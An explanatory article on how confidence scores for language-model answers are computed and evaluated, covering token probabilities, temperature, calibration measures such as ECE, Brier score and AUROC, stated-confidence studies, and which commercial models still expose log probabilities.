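# What confidence scores show when language models are confidently wrong

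## What is a confidence score, and what makes an error a confident one?

A confidence score is a number that estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be correct. Developers use these scores to decide which answers to accept, which to send to a human reviewer, and when the system should decline to answer. A wrong answer with a high score is usually called a confident error. The system accepts it without review, whereas a low score would have flagged it and limited the harm.

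The meaning of a confidence score depends on where the number comes from, so it helps to start with how a model produces an answer.

### From logits to an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes one raw number, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

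pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

To turn logits into probabilities, the model divides each logit z by a temperature T, raises e to that power, and divides the result by the sum of the results for all logits, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the logits unchanged.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service agent has four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Their logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9% at a temperature of 1. The leading token's probability rises to 86.9% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45.3% at a temperature of 2. The model and the logits are the same in all three cases, so a token probability means little as a measure of confidence unless one also knows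 the temperature.

A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and the loop starts again. No step in the loop compares the answer with the facts. The model computes probabilities only for single tokens, so anyone who wants a probability for a whole answer has to choose a way to combine them.

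### Two families of score

Logit-based confidence uses these token probabilities directly. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, studied networks that sort images and documents into classes, and took the softmax probability of the chosen class as the network's confidence. They found that the networks of the day were more accurate than those of a decade earlier, but much more confident than their accuracy warranted. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, asked whether the probabilities that three early language models (T5, BART and GPT-2) gave their answers matched how often those answers were right, and found that the answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

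Two years later, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022), reported better results. Large models' probabilities matched their accuracy well on multiple-choice questions, provided the model saw the options and answered with a letter. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made the match significantly worse.

Verbalised confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes as part of its reply. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow each answer to an arithmetic problem with a confidence level such as "61%" or "medium". They did not use token probabilities because, they argued, these express uncertainty about how to phrase a claim rather than about the claim itself, such as whether a vaccine will work.

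Verbalised scores have also spread because any model that writes text can produce a number on request, whereas many commercial models do not let outsiders see their logits, as *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out. Where companies do give access, it can be partial. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed the probabilities of only the twenty most likely tokens at each position. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) lists three other approaches: training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes, reading the network's internal activity, and sampling many answers to see whether they agree. Basic logit-based and verbalised scores do not need a second model, access to the network's inner layers, or repeated runs.

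### Three different things called confidence

Much of the confusion about confident errors comes from using one word for three quantities.

One kind of confidence score is the probability that the model produces a particular sequence of words, calculated from the logits. This probability can be low for reasons unrelated to doubt. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of a question about the first US president, where "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are both correct, and all the acceptable phrasings split the probability between them. It can also be high for reasons unrelated to knowledge. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates this with a model predicting the next toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Always answering "heads" is right most often, so a model that has learned to predict well should put all its probability on that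 word. Good training would then lead the model to give "heads" a probability of 100%, even though that answer would be wrong 40% of the time.

Another is the probability that the answer is correct, which is what most readers assume a confidence score to be. Verbalised confidence is meant to estimate this probability, as is a method that Kadavath and colleagues call P(True), in which the model evaluates its own proposed answer and the score is the probability it assigns to the token "True". Either estimate can be wrong. A model generates a stated "90%" token by token, like any other text, so *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats a printed probability as a separate channel from the token probabilities. A model could print "90" when that token had a probability of only 40%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that stated numbers may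 partly reflect the wording of the prompt or the habit of following instructions.

The remaining quantity is a mark that someone awards after grading the answer. If a model states 90% and turns out to be wrong, a grader might record a penalty of 0.81, or subtract points in proportion to the confidence. Token probabilities and stated percentages can be computed for a question whose answer nobody knows yet, but a mark can't, because it depends on the answer key as well as the confidence. A probability also always lies between 0 and 1, so a "confidence" below zero must be something else, such as a signed score that counts wrong answers as negative.

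### Calibration, Brier score and AUROC

Scores need checking against outcomes, and the field has a handful of standard measures for this. All of them need the answer key.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. In the standard definition, which Guo and colleagues use, a perfectly calibrated model satisfies

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Such a model still gets one in ten of its 90% confidence answers wrong, so confident errors are evidence of bad calibration only when they happen more often than the confidence scores predict.

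The simplest summary is the calibration gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. It is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. Its weakness is that the two cancel out: a model that is too sure on hard questions and too timid on easy ones can have a gap of zero. Expected calibration error (ECE) partly fixes this by sorting answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten, and comparing confidence with accuracy inside each bin:

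ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the number of answers and nₘ is the number in bin m. ECE is the average distance between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The result depends on how the bins are drawn. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of answers in each, so ECE figures from different papers are not always comparable.

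The Brier score dispenses with bins. It goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper on how to grade weather forecasts. For n answers with confidences cᵢ and outcomes yᵢ (1 if right, 0 if wrong) it is

Brier = (1/n) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

or the average squared distance between confidence and outcome. Lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25, and a blind guesser on four-option questions who honestly reports 25% scores 0.1875 on average. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked fifteen commercial models to state their confidence on 200 four-option questions, the scores ran from 0.103 to 0.367, and five of the fifteen did worse than the blind guesser.

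The squaring makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting their true probability. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, put it, rules of this kind encourage a forecaster to be careful and honest. The algebra is short. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the model reports p, the expected penalty is

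q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the report p, so the expected penalty is smallest when p = q. This is no longer true if the penalty is the distance between report and outcome, without squaring. If q = 0.7, for example, the expected penalty becomes 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, so the best strategy is to claim certainty.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule either. A model can get a perfect ECE by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, even though identical scores don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with half of the answers right, and found that giving every answer a score of 0.5 produced an ECE of zero.

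That missing help is discrimination: how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but the number has a simpler reading. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and write c⁺ and c⁻ for their confidences:

AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ × P(c⁺ = c⁻)

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested the model DeepSeek V4 Flash on questions that depended on a term with a special local meaning, without giving the definition. The model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with an AUROC of about 0.62.

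AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so halving every confidence leaves it unchanged. For this reason, *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) says that AUROC conveys no information about calibration.

### Ten questions at 90%

Suppose a model answers ten questions, reports 90% confidence on each, and gets seven right and three wrong. All three mistakes are confident errors.

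Mean confidence is 0.9 and accuracy is 0.7, so the calibration gap is 20 points. All ten answers fall into one bin, so ECE is also 0.20. For the Brier score, each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 0.07 + 2.43 = 2.50, and dividing by ten gives 0.25. All 21 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one are tied, so AUROC is 0.5.

None of these summary figures, on its own, gives the confident errors away. Each of them could have come from a batch of ten with no error anywhere near 90%:

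| Measure | Value here | Another batch of ten with the same value |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration gap | +0.20 | all at 60%, four right |
| ECE | 0.20 | all at 60%, four right |
| Brier score | 0.25 | all at 50%, any number right |
| AUROC | 0.5 | all at 70%, seven right |

The gap between mean confidence and accuracy comes closest to revealing the confident errors, because it shows that the model was overconfident. Together with the mean confidence, it makes the errors visible, since a calibrated model would average one mistake in ten answers at 90% confidence and this one made three. The Brier score reveals them only before averaging, when the three wrong answers account for 2.43 of the 2.50 points. The average is 0.25, the same as for a model that gives every answer 50% confidence.

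AUROC hides the errors completely. It would do so even if it were perfect. Move the seven right answers up to 99% and the three wrong ones to 95%, and AUROC jumps from 0.5 to 1, although the wrong answers now carry more confidence than before. (This ranking would be useful all the same, since a cutoff at 97% would catch every mistake.)

Ten questions are also very few. A model whose 90% really meant 90% would still make three or more mistakes in ten about 7% of the time. With more questions that kind of luck washes out, but a different problem appears, because rare confident errors vanish into the average. Take a thousand answers at 99.99% confidence with a single one wrong. ECE is 0.0009 and the Brier score about 0.001, both superb, and yet a model that is right 99.99% of the time should make one such mistake in ten thousand answers. Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose a measure for this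 situation, the calibrated size ratio:

CSR = (1/n) × Σ 1 / (1 − cᵢ), summing over the wrong answers only

The value should be about 1 for a calibrated model. It is 10 for the thousand answers, which means we would expect this error from a test ten times as large. It is 3 for the ten-question example.

### Where the line for "confident" falls

Calling an error confident requires a threshold, and researchers choose different ones. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a logit-based confidence score, the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and sets the threshold at 0.95. This sorts a model's answers into four groups, according to whether they are right or wrong and above or below the threshold. An ordinary error rate combines the two groups of wrong answers. On 22,267 factual questions, the base version of Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B gave 9,909 wrong answers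 below the threshold and only 38 above it. The version that Meta had trained to follow instructions gave 596 wrong answers above it.

For verbalised confidence, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) counts a wrong answer as a high-confidence error if the model rated its own confidence at 9 out of 10 or more. By that definition, the ten-question example has a high-confidence error rate of 30%. With a threshold of 0.95, the same answers would give a rate of zero. Any count of confident errors therefore needs to be reported with its threshold and the kind of confidence used.

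In the legal audit, the rate of high-confidence errors is a share of all cases, so it depends on how often a model is wrong as well as on how sure it sounds. On modern statutory cases, ChatGPT had the highest average confidence of the three systems, 9.4 out of 10, but the lowest rate of high-confidence errors, 6.7%, compared with 31.7% for Meta AI.

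## How is confidence read from token probabilities, and what does a wrong answer get?

When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, researchers can convert the logits for A to D into a confidence score in several ways. For the same wrong answer, one method can give 0.97 and another −4.

### Scores for a choice among options

The simplest score is the probability of the chosen option. A researcher takes the logits of the permitted answers, converts them to probabilities with softmax, and keeps the largest:

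chosen-option probability = maxₖ pₖ, where pₖ is the probability of option k

The softmax sum usually runs over the options alone and leaves out the rest of the vocabulary.

The top-two margin is the chosen option's probability minus the runner-up's. It is close to 1 when one option has nearly all the probability and close to 0 when the top two are nearly equal. It can't be negative, because the chosen option is the one with the highest probability.

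Neither of these scores needs the answer key, but the log-probability gap does. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, use it to compare how language models and people arrive at answers:

gap = log p(correct answer) − log p(wrong answer)

One of their questions asks for the capital of Illinois. The correct answer is Springfield, and the tempting wrong one is Chicago. The gap is positive if the model gives Springfield the higher probability and negative if Chicago's is higher. Both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels out, so at a temperature of 1 the gap is one logit minus the other, with no upper or lower limit. Computing it requires knowing the right answer, so it is useful for testing models but can't help a user with a new question.

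### One wrong answer, worked through

Suppose the logits for A, B, C and D are 6, 2, 1 and 0. The model picks A, but the correct answer is B. The exponentials of the logits are 403.4, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 414.5. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.973, 0.018, 0.007 and 0.002. The table shows what the wrong answer gets at a temperature of 1 and at a temperature of 2, which halves the logits to 3, 1, 0.5 and 0 before softmax.

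| Measure | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (chosen, wrong) | 0.973 | 0.789 |
| Probability of B (correct) | 0.018 | 0.107 |
| Top-two margin | +0.955 | +0.682 |
| Gap, correct minus chosen | −4 | −2 |

If A had been the correct answer, its probability of 0.97 and the margin of about 0.96 would have been the same, so nothing in the four logits shows that the answer is wrong. The gap is negative only because the answer key says B. A gap of −4 means that the model gave the wrong answer about 55 times the probability of the right one (e⁴ ≈ 55), not that it had doubts about A. A more negative gap would mean a stronger lead for the wrong answer.

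The second column shows the effect of temperature. Temperature divides every logit by the same number, so the order of the options never changes and A still comes first, but its lead is smaller. With the threshold of 0.95 that Huang and colleagues used, this answer is a confident error at a temperature of 1 and an ordinary error at 2. Its contribution to the Brier score falls from 0.95 to 0.62, even though the model's answer is the same and still wrong.

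Developers use this property to correct overconfidence through temperature scaling. They find the temperature at which confidence best matches accuracy on a set of questions with known answers, then use it for all later questions, although a temperature that suits clean inputs may not suit inputs with typos. This can correct average confidence while leaving confidence in individual wrong answers nearly as high as before. In an image recognition example from *Consistency Calibration* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a network assigned a confidence of 0.997 to a wrong label, and temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.903.

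Softmax also compresses large differences at the top of the scale. Raising A's logit in the example from 6 to 8 moves its probability from 0.973 to 0.996. Two more points take it to 0.9995, and another two to 0.9999, while the gap moves in even steps from −4 to −6, −8 and −10. Once the probability has passed 0.99, it is therefore a poor measure of how far ahead the leading answer is, and software that rounds to two decimals would show the last three cases as 1.00. A modest lead can also produce a high score. With only two options, a lead of three logits is enough for 0.95.

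### Answers longer than one token

A natural confidence score for a longer answer is the probability of the whole sequence, which is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so twenty tokens at 0.95 each have a combined probability of only 0.36.

The usual remedy is to take the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CONFCLIP*, do this to obtain a confidence score for use in training:

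length-normalised likelihood = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the same score Huang and colleagues used. Mean token probability is the ordinary average, (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n. Both require only the probability of each token the model wrote, with no information about the alternatives.

But averaging can hide doubt about a wrong answer, because most tokens in a sentence have little to do with whether it is true. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" in six tokens. It gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.4 and each of the other five 0.99, since they mostly repeat the question. The whole sequence has a probability of 0.38, which fairly reflects the doubt about "Sydney", but the length-normalised likelihood is 0.85 and the mean token probability is 0.89. If the model puts the same wrong name in a sentence of twenty tokens, with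 the other nineteen at 0.99, these two scores rise to about 0.95 and 0.96, even though the probability of "Sydney" is still 0.4.

A single improbable token lowers the length-normalised likelihood, which is a geometric mean, more than it lowers the mean token probability. If the model had given "Sydney" a probability of 0.01, the six-token answer would have a length-normalised likelihood of 0.46 and a mean token probability of 0.83.

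P(True), the self-evaluation score from Kadavath and colleagues, gets around the length problem because the model judges its own answer in a single word. If one counts only the replies "True" and "False", the formula is

P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_True − z_False)))

so a lead of two logits for "True" gives 0.88. This requires a second run of the model and access to the logits from that run. The four logits in the worked example do not determine it: a model that picked A with a probability of 0.97 could go on to give "True" 0.9 or 0.3. A low value on a wrong answer would be a useful warning. But the same misconception that led to A in the first run can lead to "True" in the second.

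### Split answers and forced replies

A model can also split its probability among several wordings of one answer, as in Kadavath and colleagues' example of George Washington, and this can affect wrong answers.

A model can give a wrong answer because the probability of the correct one is split among several wordings. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.35, and "Canberra", "It is Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" 0.20 each. The correct answer has a total probability of 0.60, but the most probable single reply is "Sydney".

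Splitting probability between different wordings of the same answer can hide a confident error. If a model gives the wrong answer "Sydney" a probability of 0.48 and "It is Sydney" 0.46, the reply gets a score of 0.48 and a top-two margin of 0.02. Both numbers suggest the model is uncertain, although it puts 94% of the probability on one wrong city.

Forcing the model to answer with a letter or a single word removes the split, but the score then covers only the permitted replies. In the earlier example, with logits of 6, 2, 1 and 0, A has a probability of 0.97 among the four letters. If some other token, perhaps the first word of "None of these", had a logit of 8, A's probability over all five tokens would be 0.12. A would still score 0.97 among the letters, even though the model's most probable reply was something else.

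Hu and colleagues tested only base models, because the later training that turns a base model into an assistant can shift probability to tokens irrelevant to the correct answer. Their gap compares only the first tokens of the two answers, so it would be zero for New York against New Orleans in any model that reads "New" as a separate token.

### When the reasoning comes first

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. By the time such a model reaches the answer itself, the preceding text may have left only one plausible continuation. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes the probability of the final answer a poor proxy for the model's actual confidence. They do not test the claim separately, but the arithmetic shows how it could happen. The probability of an answer a to a question q is an average over all the reasoning r that the model might have written:

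p(a | q) = Σᵣ p(r | q) × p(a | q, r)

The logits at the end of one reply give only the last factor, p(a | q, r), for the one chain of reasoning the model happened to write. Suppose the reasoning leads to B in 60% of a model's attempts at a problem and to C in the other 40%, and the model then states its conclusion with a probability of 0.999. The final token has a probability of 0.999 in every attempt, but the probability that the model answers B is about 0.6.

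Zhang and colleagues instead use the length-normalised likelihood of the entire response, including the reasoning. This score takes in the uncertain steps, but it also has the padding problem from the Sydney example on a much larger scale. A reasoning step can also have a low probability just because there were several good ways to continue. Running the model many times and counting its answers estimates the average in the formula more directly, but takes much more compute.

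### Which errors stay confident

Wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones, but this doesn't hold for some kinds of question. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (Mikami and Yanaka, 2026) looked for such questions using 5,737 pairs of Japanese sentences. The model had to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, answering "yes", "no" or "unknown". The judgments depend on focus particles, small words such as *mo* ("also") and *shika* ("only") that single out one part of a sentence against unstated alternatives.

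The researchers measured confidence in four models: Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, two sizes of Swallow-3.1 (versions of Llama with extra training on Japanese text), and the Japanese model LLM-jp-4-8B. They applied softmax to the logits of the three replies alone and used the largest probability as the score. This score is the chosen-option probability when the model is forced to give a one-word reply.

Scores for right answers clustered near the top, and scores for wrong answers were lower. Mikami and Yanaka describe the models' confidence as well calibrated, but this comparison is evidence that the scores help separate right answers from wrong ones, not that they match how often the answers are right.

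The 8-billion-parameter Swallow still gave 262 wrong answers with scores above 0.95, the 70-billion-parameter Swallow gave 96, and LLM-jp gave 214. The models' overall accuracies were 72%, 70% and 83%, so these confident errors made up roughly a sixth, a twentieth and a fifth of their mistakes, respectively. These shares are approximate because the accuracies are averages over two versions of the prompt. The two Swallow models were about equally accurate, but the larger one made far fewer confident errors. LLM-jp was the most accurate of the three, but its mistakes were the most likely to be confident ones.

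Two phenomena accounted for more than 60% of these confident errors, and for over 90% in the larger Swallow and LLM-jp. One is presupposition, information that a sentence takes for granted. "Taro also came" presupposes that somebody else came. "Taro might have come too" presupposes the same thing, because "might" casts doubt only on Taro's arrival. On the 1,057 pairs that depend on presupposition, the larger Swallow was right 26% of the time and LLM-jp 34%, about as often as random guessing among three replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which Mikami and Yanaka left out of the confidence analysis, was right on 42% of these pairs, compared with 85% on the full set.

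The other is surface similarity. *Taro-shika ko-nakatta* means "Only Taro came", and *Taro-wa ko-nakatta* means "Taro did not come". The two sentences differ by one particle and contradict each other. The researchers examined the internal representations of five models and found that "only" sentences of this kind were on average closer to similarly worded negative sentences than to a differently worded sentence with the same meaning. The differences were small, between 0.003 and 0.028 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, but they were in the same direction in every model.

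These mistakes were also stable. Mikami and Yanaka made variants of each pair by changing only the content words, such as nouns and verbs, and checked how often a model gave two variants the same reply. On the presupposition questions, LLM-jp gave the same reply about 92% of the time but was right only 34% of the time. Its high confidence reflected a consistent error in how it handled the construction, so asking the same thing about a different person or event would rarely have exposed the mistake.

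A further analysis traced the models' choices through their layers, the stages of computation from input to output. In all five models, the leading reply tended to stop changing at an earlier layer when confidence was higher. The rank correlations ranged from a weak −0.18 to a strong −0.77. They cover right and wrong answers together, so this evidence links an early choice to high confidence but not to a correct answer.

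### Which models still show their probabilities

All of these scores depend on access to token probabilities, and OpenAI and Google have been restricting that access. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, without support for log probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities, which is the form companies supply) or a custom temperature.

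For the rest of the GPT-6 family, access to token probabilities depends on whether the model is reasoning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. At best, then, token probabilities are available only from the cheaper models with reasoning switched off. The changelog's announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17 does not mention log probabilities.

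Access can also be partial. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers compared the token probabilities they could get from several earlier models. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives for each token. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the token they wrote. One developer got a server error when requesting two or more alternatives, but another later got twenty from GPT-5.4. The probabilities of the written tokens are enough to compute a length-normalised likelihood, but the top-two margin also requires the runner-up's probability, and the gap requires that of the correct answer, which may be much further down the list.

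Google introduced log probabilities for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, presented them as a way to see why a model chose one word over another. The next generation of Gemini models does not return them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests that had worked until that day failed with a message that the model did not support the feature. Another developer, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug. The reply was that the system was working as intended and "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models".

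Developers can call Anthropic's Claude models through OpenAI's software library, but in 2025 Anthropic's compatibility table listed the log-probability setting as "ignored".

Models with downloadable weights have no such restriction. Anyone running one can read every logit at every step, choose the temperature and compute any of the scores above. Mikami and Yanaka measured confidence in four such models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, so their figures for confident errors come from models much weaker than the strongest commercial ones.

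## How do models state their confidence, and how high is it when they are wrong?

When a company withholds token probabilities, a developer can still ask the model to state how sure it is as a percentage. The usual problem with these scores is saturation, meaning most are near the top of the scale whether the answers are right or wrong.

### Ways of asking

The most direct way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a number along with the answer. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) told models to answer a question and then give an integer from 0 ("no confidence") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). In a variant called top-K prompting, the model is asked for several guesses at once, each with its own number.

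A developer can also use a second question to ask how confident the model is in an answer already in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked this question in three forms. They asked for a percentage, they asked whether the answer was true and computed P(True) from the logits, and they asked for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

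Researchers have to choose how to convert phrases into numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced the seven phrases evenly from 0 to 1, so "very high" counts as certainty, and a wrong answer with that label gets the maximum Brier penalty of 1. If "very high" instead stood for the middle of the top seventh of the scale, about 0.93, the penalty would be 0.86.

The last method is to ask the same question many times. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) reports that earlier researchers saw a model give one answer with 100% confidence and then, on a second run, a different answer with 95%. Suppose ten runs produce answer A six times at 100% and answer B four times at 95%. The average stated confidence is 98%, which hides the disagreement. The share of runs that agree on A is 60%, and weighting each vote by its stated confidence changes this only to 61%, so nearly all the useful information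 comes from counting the answers.

### Who gave the answer

A model can give the same answer a very different confidence score depending on where the answer appears in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open-weight models on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For each question, they filled in each of the four options as the answer and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. They did this once with the answer in the model's own turn and once with it in the user's message.

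Confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the model's own turn, by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with phrases. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the increases were 8, 11 and 22 points. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with the user, would produce the opposite pattern.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues interpret the effect as trust in the model's own process, on the assumption that it must have had grounds for any answer it gave. But the researchers had written the answers in themselves, three of every four deliberately wrong, so the models were responding to an answer's position in the transcript. The effect was clearest for a group of wrong answers that received confidence close to 0% when presented as the user's suggestion and up to 60% when presented as the model's own.

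This suggests that an easy remedy is to paste the model's answer into a new user message before asking about it. On MMLU, the average ECE was lower by 0.10 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases.

### Why the numbers bunch at 90, 95 and 100

The six models that Dai and Wang tested each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values on a confidence scale from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases. GPT-5.2 and the larger Qwen3 model most often gave 95, while Meta's two Llama 4 models most often gave 90.

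These favourites promise more than they deliver. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time when it stated 100, and GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when it stated 95. Gemini's overall accuracy was 78%, so a stated 100 seems to have meant almost nothing. (Dai and Wang also report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, which is hard to square with this. If all the answers came from a single pool, these figures would cap AUROC at about 0.57. They are averages over three datasets, which may differ a lot.)

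One explanation is that models reproduce numbers that are common in written text. Dai and Wang tested this by changing the scale. When they raised the bottom to 60, so that 60 meant no confidence, the replies still clustered near the top. Models also still tended to give round numbers on awkward ranges such as 0 to 73.

A confidence scale from 0 to 20 worked best. The researchers measured this with metacognitive efficiency, a ratio from psychology that is 1 when confidence captures all the available information about which answers are right. Moving from a 0–100 scale to 0–20 raised the ratio modestly, from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2, from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and gave the worst results for every model on the underlying measure of sensitivity.

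### Right and wrong answers in two 2025 studies

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) gives a typical example of a confident error. A model named Geoffrey Hinton as the recipient of the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, with a stated confidence of 93%, but the winner was Michio Sugeno.

Chhikara tested nine models on three sets of factual questions and reported accuracy and ECE for each. When a model gets almost every answer wrong, these two numbers are enough to estimate its average confidence on wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini got 8.5% of the questions right on SimpleQA, a set of short questions chosen to be hard, and had an ECE of 0.75. If it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 0.83. Its average on wrong answers must then have been between 0.82 and 0.91, whatever confidence it stated on the right ones. For GPT-4o, with 35% accuracy and an ECE of 0.45, the same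 reasoning gives an average of at least 0.69 on wrong answers.

Psychologists have found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives, and Chhikara's main experiment tested whether models do too. It added four options to each question, the correct answer and three plausible wrong answers, called distractors. GPT-4o's ECE on SimpleQA fell from 0.450 to 0.037.

Most of this improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. Displaying the correct answer made the questions easier, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73%. Its ECE fell by 0.41 while its accuracy rose by 0.38, so its mean confidence can have dropped by at most about ten points.

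On TriviaQA, an easier set, distractors made GPT-4o's calibration slightly worse, raising its ECE from 0.071 to 0.083. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.044 of the ECE, because GPT-4o got 95.6% of these questions right and confidence can't exceed 100%. The rest must be underconfidence, so Chhikara's suggestion that the options inflated the model's confidence can't be the whole explanation.

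Podolak and Verma tested how well a model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They gave DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, 270 questions ranging from trivia to competition mathematics. When the model had to answer at once and then state its confidence, AUROC was 0.56, barely above chance. The researchers then forced it to reason first. Whenever the model was about to stop before using all its allotted tokens, their software added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

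With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, accuracy rose from 41% to 63% and AUROC from 0.56 to 0.80. Mean stated confidence stayed at about 95% on right answers and fell to about 80% on wrong ones. This difference is very useful for ranking answers, but a user who sees 80% next to an answer will probably believe it.

On the 126 questions that only required recalling a fact, about 200 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but barely changed accuracy, which went from 51% to 53%. Better mathematics therefore does not explain the whole improvement. The reasoning seems to help by putting rival answers into the text. For example, when asked where Charles Babbage was born, the model might write Cambridge, consider London, then return to Cambridge with less confidence. A separate model that read only the reasoning could closely reproduce the confidence scores.

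Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden store of uncertainty, and that its stated confidence only summarises the alternatives it has written out. Their results fit this view but don't settle it, because they come from one model, and an AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions without any reasoning means that some information was available from the start.

### Leading models in 2026

The longest public record of stated confidence is Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, which tests models on 2,500 expert-level questions that Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety compiled. Models give a confidence estimate with each answer. The leaderboard reports root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. This measure gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.

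When the benchmark launched in early 2025, accuracy was below 10% and calibration error was above 80 points. Both have since improved a great deal. The table shows the figures for four models that Scale Labs had published by May 2026. The last column shows the confidence a model would have to state on every question to produce the same calibration error.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Equivalent constant confidence |
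|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |

By the autumn, the top entry on the leaderboard had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39. The lowest calibration error was 20, for a model with 46.5% accuracy. A model with that accuracy would have the same error if it gave every answer a confidence of about 67%.

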